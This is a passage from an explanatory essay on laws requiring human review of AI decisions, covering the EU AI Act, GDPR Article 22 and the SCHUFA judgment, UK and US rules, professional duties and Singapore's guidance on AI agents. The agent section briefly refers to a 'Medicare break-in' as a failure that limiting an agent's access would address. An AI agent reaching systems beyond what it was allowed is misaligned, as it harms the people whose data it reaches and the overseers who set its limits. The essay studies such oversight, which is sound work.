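The provider's oversight duties depend on the system's risks, its autonomy and where people use it. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law can exempt police and border authorities. Separate confirmation is important given how rarely nurses' double-checks were independent.

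Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. That means appointing someone who is allowed to use the override that the provider must supply. An employer would have trouble meeting this requirement if the person overseeing its applicant-ranking system were a trainee with no power to change the ranking.

Article 14 covers two of the things a person needs in order to answer for machine work, knowledge and the power to refuse, but it doesn't mention time. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, also criticizes the Act for making providers responsible for overseers' awareness of automation bias, because the system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias too. A software company can put a warning in the manual, but the warning won't help much if the overseer's manager sets a target for agreeing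 with the software, as naviHealth reportedly did. The analysis also questions how anyone could enforce a duty about awareness, since a regulator can check that a warning exists much more easily than it can check what an overseer was aware of at the time.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

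A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore use a hiring system that went on the market in November 2027 for years without either duty. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied to every provider and deployer since February 2025, whether or not their system is high-risk. It originally required them to make their best efforts to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 27, 2026, they have only had to take measures that support its development, and they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union says it made the change because the original requirement burdened companies,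 especially small ones. Some advice is out of date. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), published in November, still says employers must ensure adequate literacy.

The consulting firm in the warehouse example could probably satisfy the new Article 4 with a short course suited to the account manager's job, even if the manager learned little. Even after a 20-hour course, doctors in the Pakistani trial were still susceptible to a model's errors.

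### Most office work is not high-risk

The listed areas include recruiting and managing workers, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and the courts. The list doesn't include warehouse demand forecasts, contract summaries, marketing plans or most computer code. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes the high-risk category as limited to systems that pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

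Whether a chatbot counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. Under the draft guidelines, a general-purpose system is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. A company that gives a general-purpose tool a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties. So a personnel manager who has a chatbot rank job applicants may create far more legal work for the firm than a consultant who has it forecast demand. The guidelines are neither final nor binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

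A system may still fall into the category even if an employer has a person formally make the final decision. Legal 500 reports that the draft guidelines look at how much the system influences that decision. There is an exception for listed systems that don't materially influence the outcome. In one of its examples, the European Commission denies this exception to a recruitment system because the system's recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. A listed system that profiles individuals never qualifies for the exception, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

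### A definition of human review that already applies

The European Commission confirms that the AI Act's transparency rules have applied since August 2, 2026. One of them requires an organization that uses AI to generate text informing the public on a matter of public interest to label the text, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

For this review, the European Commission's guidelines (2026) require one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgment to deliberately examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the grammar, running an automated review, giving quick approval or merely having an editorial policy doesn't count. If AI makes a substantive change after the sign-off, the exemption lapses. These requirements are close to the strong checkpoint for the warehouse report, which also requires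 a new check when the report changes.

The warehouse report would need no label, because the rule doesn't cover internal documents or text that a firm prepares only for its client. The reports that EY and KPMG published under their own names are closer to what it covers, because the European Commission says matters of public interest include economic and scientific developments that may be subject to public debate. If the rule had governed those reports, having guidelines that called for human oversight would not have been enough for KPMG; someone would have had to follow them.

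Even so, the rule doesn't require anyone to review the text. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), a law firm's commentary, an organization that leaves off the label must have a human take real responsibility for accuracy. An organization that doesn't want to do this can label the text and publish it unchecked. Breaking the rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for the missing label, not for the invented footnotes.

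### When does a human step count?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

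Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalized in 2018, a decision is still solely automated if a person merely approves whatever the machine produces, so an organization can't avoid these rules by adding such a person. For human review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard to Uber in 2023. Drivers had lost access to the app over alleged fraud, and Uber replied that its staff had made the decisions. The court found that Uber hadn't shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic.

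In the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered a decision shared by two organizations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

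The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender doesn't know how SCHUFA produced the score. A decision can therefore count as automated even when a person makes the final choice, if an earlier score has in practice settled the result.

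The GDPR remains in force, and the Digital Omnibus on AI did not change it. A separate plan to simplify EU data protection rules was still a proposal in late 2026, when the Council of the EU agreed its position, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, and the new provisions took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The government can make regulations on what counts as meaningful in particular cases.

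The test resembles the European one, but failing it has milder consequences. UK organizations may now make most of their significant decisions automatically, with tighter limits where they use sensitive information such as health data. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. In AI guidance issued before the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, expects reviewers to check recommendations actively, weigh them against other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against them.

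### The clerk who approves every score

Suppose a lender's clerk receives 400 loan applications a day, each scored by a machine, and accepts every score. In an eight-hour day, the clerk has 72 seconds for each application.

| | Clerk who accepts every score unread | Clerk who reads the file and can overrule the score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Solely automated, so the lender needs an exception and safeguards | Probably a human decision, unless the score still settles almost every case |
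| UK law | No meaningful human involvement, so the lender must offer the safeguards | Probably meaningful |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk system, and the lender probably breaches Article 26 if the clerk lacks training or authority | Still a high-risk system, but with oversight that could comply |

Perfect agreement with the score, like a low refusal rate, proves little by itself. A court would want to know whether the clerk opened the files, understood the score and could have rejected it without repercussions. The lender could support its case with records of what the clerk examined or with results from tests that used planted errors.

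The time available for review may be the most telling evidence. *Flow-by-Flow* expresses the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items, *L* is the time a proper review of each item takes, and *C* is the reviewers' total time. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the clerk's 400 applications need 4,000 minutes, but the clerk has only 480. The lender would need nine clerks (author's calculation).

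Hiring more reviewers only postpones the overload if the workload keeps growing. In the paper's model, when the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays the overload by 2.6 years. The model is theoretical and concerns places such as patent offices and courts, where outsiders can submit as much as they like. But it exposes a more general weakness in oversight laws, since none of the European or UK rules above limits the number of decisions per reviewer.

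### The United States

The United States has no general federal law like Article 14 or Article 22. Its requirements for human review come mostly from states and fall into three main types.

Since January 2025, a California law has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified health professional must make that decision, considering the patient's own medical history and circumstances. The law targets the kind of practice alleged in the nH Predict lawsuit, though that case concerns Medicare plans, which are mainly subject to federal rules. It is easy to verify the title of the person who signs, but hard to verify that a physician with a long queue of denials gives each patient any real thought.

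**Review inside government.** Spatola cites a policy brief on Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana, which are developing rules for public agencies based on inventories of AI systems, impact assessments and human review. Spatola calls this real progress but wants agencies to test whether officials can still detect a system's failures after using it for a long time.

Under California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, as under the UK's approach, human review can change which rules apply. California's regulations cover businesses that use technology to replace or substantially replace human judgment in significant decisions such as hiring. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such technology have until January 1, 2027 to comply. In some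 cases, a covered business can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of letting people opt out.

The White House has concentrated on the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

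These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September. The commitments are voluntary, and they don't cover how a hospital or a consulting firm should check a model's output. They could make the developers more accountable, since an outside auditor can ask questions that an employee might avoid. But an auditor who finds a problem needs to be able to report it to someone who can act on it.

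### Lawyers and auditors

Professional duties apply no matter which tool is used, so they don't depend on a list of high-risk uses. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. Lawyers must understand the tool's abilities and limits well enough to use it competently, protect clients' confidential information, and check the output as closely as the tool and the task require. Senior lawyers must also supervise how others in the firm use it.

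The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own binding rules. In federal court, however, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances. The judges who fined lawyers for invented citations could therefore do so without a new law about AI.

Auditors have a stricter duty to keep evidence. Under US standards for audits of public companies, the file must allow an experienced auditor with no connection to the job to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. A note saying "The model flagged no unusual transactions" would not be enough. A file with only the account manager's name and a date would also fail, while the analyst's record of tracing the forecast to the sales data might well pass.

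Good records don't show whether automated tools improve the work. In June 2025 Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reported that the largest firms were not formally measuring how their tools affected audit quality.

Management consultants have no comparable license to lose. The firm that wrote the warehouse report doesn't have to keep a file that an outsider could follow unless the client's contract requires it. A wholesaler could write the auditors' standard into its next contract, which would entitle someone to inspect the evidence.

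### AI agents

Singapore has some of the most specific government guidance on agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. Organizations should:

- assess the risks first, and limit what an agent can do and which tools and data it can reach
- make named people accountable, and require human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action
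- test agents before launch and monitor them afterwards
- give users the information and training they need

The framework also recommends checking whether human oversight remains effective over time, because reviewers may come to trust an agent that has worked well before. The framework is voluntary, but laws still apply to whatever an organization's agents do. Its first recommendation, to limit an agent's access, addresses the kind of failure behind the Medicare break-in.

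The EU's transparency rules address a different problem with agents, that outsiders may not know whom to hold accountable. According to Jones Walker, under the guidelines an agent should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. A supplier negotiating with a purchasing agent would then at least know which company to complain to.

### Do oversight mandates make things worse?

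In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that they have two flaws. The first is that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies call for, as experiments on automation bias suggest.

The second flaw follows from the first. If officials and the public believe that a person will catch the errors, an agency can more easily adopt an algorithm that would otherwise look too unreliable or controversial. When the algorithm fails, the front-line worker takes the blame as a "moral crumple zone," and the officials who bought the system and the company that sold it are more likely to escape it. On this view, an ineffective safeguard can be worse than none, because without one the agency would have had to defend the algorithm on its own merits.

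Green would move the burden from the individual to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Some recent law meets part of Green's criticism. Under both the GDPR guidelines and the UK test, a person who has no influence over a decision doesn't count as human involvement, and Article 26 will require overseers to have competence and authority. Hannah Ruschemeier and Lukas Hondrich, whose work on public administration Spatola cites, argue that the law separates automated decisions from human ones, but automation bias can distort a person's decision even when they have full formal power to reject the system's output. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively,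 but it doesn't require anyone to publish the share of errors that overseers catch.

Defenders of oversight mandates can reply that there are reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price identify several other roles, such as explaining a decision, treating the person affected with dignity, slowing a process down and giving the law someone to hold accountable. They criticize lawmakers for requiring a human without deciding which of these roles the human should play. For example, a clerk who is bad at spotting wrong scores might still be able to listen to an applicant explain that the debt on the file belongs to someone else.

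Mandates also create duties that other people can enforce. The Uber drivers could challenge their dismissals because the law gave them rights against solely automated decisions, and Uber then had to show what its staff had done. The woman in the *SCHUFA* case could go to court even though the agency considered its method a trade secret. Without a mandate, the only remedy might be to persuade the company to reconsider.

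This is a good defense of rights to an explanation and an appeal, but a weaker defense of having a clerk approve decisions. An appeal helps only people who know a decision was wrong and have the energy to contest it. Very few patients appealed in the nH Predict case, if the plaintiffs are right. A clerk's routine approval may even discourage appeals if applicants believe someone has already considered their case.

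Showing that a machine makes fewer mistakes than people do also isn't enough to justify weak oversight. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that where errors do severe harm, society's tolerance depends on the number of serious failures, which can rise if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. Suppose a system halves the error rate from 4% to 2%, but an agency uses it to make 5,000 decisions instead of 1,000. Errors then rise from 40 to 100 (author's illustration). That isn't necessarily worse overall, since the extra 4,000 decisions may have helped people who would otherwise have waited for months.

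Green's proposal has drawbacks too. Small agencies may lack the staff to run a proper test, and results from a trial may not hold once the work becomes routine. Officials who decide without AI also make errors, and few agencies have measured how many. An agency that had to prove the quality of its oversight of an algorithm, but not of its existing decisions, might therefore keep a worse process. A fairer test would give the same past cases, with known right answers, to officials working alone, to the algorithm alone, and to officials overseeing the algorithm at the speed the agency plans to require.
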